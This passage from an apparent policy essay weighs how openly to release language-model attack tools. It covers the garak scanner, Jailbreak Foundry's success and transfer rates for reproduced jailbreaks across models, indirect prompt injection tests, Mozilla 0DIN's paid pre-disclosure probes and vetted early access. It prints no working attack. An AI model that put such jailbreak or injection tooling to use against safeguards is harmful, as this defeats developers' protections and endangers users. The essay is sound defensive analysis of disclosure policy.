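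That is plausible, though attackers may also have moved on to newer flaws. Both results can be right, because Cyentia measured how quickly organisations fixed their machines, and a firm can block an attack at its network's edge without fixing its machines. In addition, Ransbotham and Mitra studied announcements, which may not include working code. They conclude only that full disclosure has a drawback that defenders can plan for, not that private reporting is better.

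Patches can attract attackers too. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* found that patched flaws drew more attacks on average than either secret flaws or public ones without a patch. A likely reason is that attackers can use a patch to find the flaw before many system owners have installed it.

### What changes for language models

A fix to a hosted language model, like a fix to hosted email, reaches every user at once, so attackers don't get months to exploit customers who are slow to install a patch. Anthropic, for example, added a classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of Amazon's report. In this respect, publishing a jailbreak of a hosted model is less risky than publishing an exploit for Windows. But a fix may stop only the published technique and close variations of it, and publicity can't produce a complete fix if nobody knows how to make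 one.

Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a jailbreak module for it could work for as long as people use the model. But attackers with their own copy can train it to stop refusing, so they hardly need the module. The module is more useful against someone else's application, where the attacker can't change the weights.

A single module can also work against many products. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models, 20 succeeded at least half the time on six or more models. Others transferred badly, and one had a success rate that ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. The discoverer of MS08-067 had one supplier to warn, but someone who finds a widely effective jailbreak may have to warn a dozen developers and can't reach every company that uses their models. Shared flaw reports would make this easier, but each additional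 recipient makes a leak more likely.

Working modules also let people run attacks they lack the skill to build. This helps an attacker more with a complicated search, which needs working software, than with a simple template that anyone can copy from a paper. The reproductions by Fang and colleagues fit this pattern, since released code generally helped more with complicated attacks than with simple ones. But their system can also write a module from the paper alone, so withholding the code from a detailed paper may delay a capable attacker very little.

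Attack modules also vary in their value to defenders. If a test shows that the recruiter's application is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, its builder can remove the email tool. If a jailbreak module succeeds, the builder can add a filter or choose another model, but only the model's developer can retrain it. The argument that defenders need runnable tests is therefore stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks.

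Evidence like Cyentia's will be hard to collect for jailbreaks. Its data on attacks against conventional software came from security devices in hundreds of companies. A jailbreak appears only in the logs of whoever runs the model, so if attackers run the model themselves, nobody else sees it.

### How the developers of attack tools justify release

Derczynski and colleagues admit that releasing garak may at first help malicious users attack language models. They expect it to improve safety overall, because finding weaknesses tends to make systems more secure "when they are reported". They add that published exploits have motivated research on defences in conventional security, and that language models badly need such research. The studies above would not show this benefit, because they track attacks on individual flaws rather than the long-term progress of defences.

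The argument has two weak points. It relies on experience with conventional software, where a reported flaw usually gets a patch. It also depends on people reporting what they find, which garak makes easier but can't require. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak, like Metasploit, should be used only with authorisation, but open-source software can't enforce that either.

Fang and colleagues warn that Jailbreak Foundry could make misuse easier, because it reduces the work needed to reproduce known attacks and run them at scale. They call for "responsible deployment and release practices" but don't specify any, and their own code is public. The system reveals no new techniques, since its attacks came from published papers, but it saves time for attackers as well as researchers.

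### 0DIN's staged release

Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, releases some of its attacks and sells early access to others. Its bug bounty programme pays researchers for new ways to attack AI systems. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced in 2026 that the team was releasing its scanner under the Apache 2.0 licence. The scanner is built on garak and adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and comparisons between models.

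The open version came with 179 community probes covering 35 families of vulnerability, and six more from the bug bounty. Mozilla says those six techniques worked against AI systems in actual use. Customers of the paid Enterprise edition also get nearly 500 "pre-disclosure" probes from the bounty programme, for techniques that aren't yet public. Mozilla promises to keep adding probes to the open library as it discloses more vulnerabilities, but gives no deadline in the announcement.

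Researchers are paid for their findings, and paying customers can test for a technique before most attackers know about it. Academic researchers, volunteers and companies that can't afford to pay have to wait before they can examine the newest techniques themselves. They can still use the open probes, and Mozilla offers businesses a free security assessment.

Mozilla argues that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker". The same argument could apply to the 500 probes it reserves for subscribers. Mozilla could reasonably reply that subscriptions help pay for the bounties, and that some of these techniques might never be reported without them. Holding the probes back also gives defenders some time. But a subscription is a poor safeguard unless Mozilla also checks who is buying, since criminals can subscribe too. The probes may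 also leak through ordinary use, as a benchmark's private prompts can.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What defenders get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can test immediately, including small companies and outside researchers | A working attack before anyone has had time to respond |
| Delayed release | Developers can respond first, and everyone else can test later | The same attack, which may no longer work on hosted models |
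| Vetted access | Selected organisations can test early, and others can't test at all | Nothing, unless a module leaks or an attacker passes the vetting |
| Prompts withheld, scores published | Buyers can compare models but can't test their own applications | A list of which models are easiest to attack |

Cyentia's results support delaying publication. Its sixth volume found that organisations took about a month after a patch to fix half of their vulnerable machines. Cyentia therefore recommended in the seventh volume that more time be left between a patch and the release of an exploit, and praised Google's Project Zero for adding 30 days. For a hosted model, the delay only has to last until the developer has responded, but it should have a deadline so that a developer can't postpone publication forever by doing nothing. Delay achieves less for open-weight models because old copies remain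 in use, but it does give builders time to add filters.

Some evidence about vetted access comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected large American firms early use of Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The selected firms more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the excluded ones, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from an initial 1.4%.

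The share fell because the number of disclosed flaws rose while the number exploited stayed the same. Doubling disclosures would halve the share even if it prevented no attacks. Mosk interprets the result to mean that the firms found flaws before attackers did, which may prevent attacks later. Anthropic also chose the firms, so those firms may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results.

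Glasswing gave selected firms a model for finding software flaws, but outside researchers had no access to it. After the launch, outside researchers who had previously worked only on those firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. The comparison with attack modules is loose, because Glasswing did not give firms a library of attacks. But if only large companies could use the best attack modules, independent researchers might similarly stop examining those companies' products.

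Publishing only scores gives attackers the least help of any option that still informs the public. However, readers have to trust the evaluators, because nobody else can check whether the attacks were strong or the judge was accurate. Evaluators could reduce this problem by letting an independent laboratory inspect the prompts.

The best option depends on who can use the module defensively. Thousands of builders could use a prompt injection test that plants a harmless marker in a document, and most could act on the result by limiting their application's tools, so full release after a short warning to developers seems right. Only a few developers and government laboratories need a working jailbreak that gets help with chemical weapons from most models. Vetted access would be enough for them, and other builders could do little with the module except confirm that their model is vulnerable.
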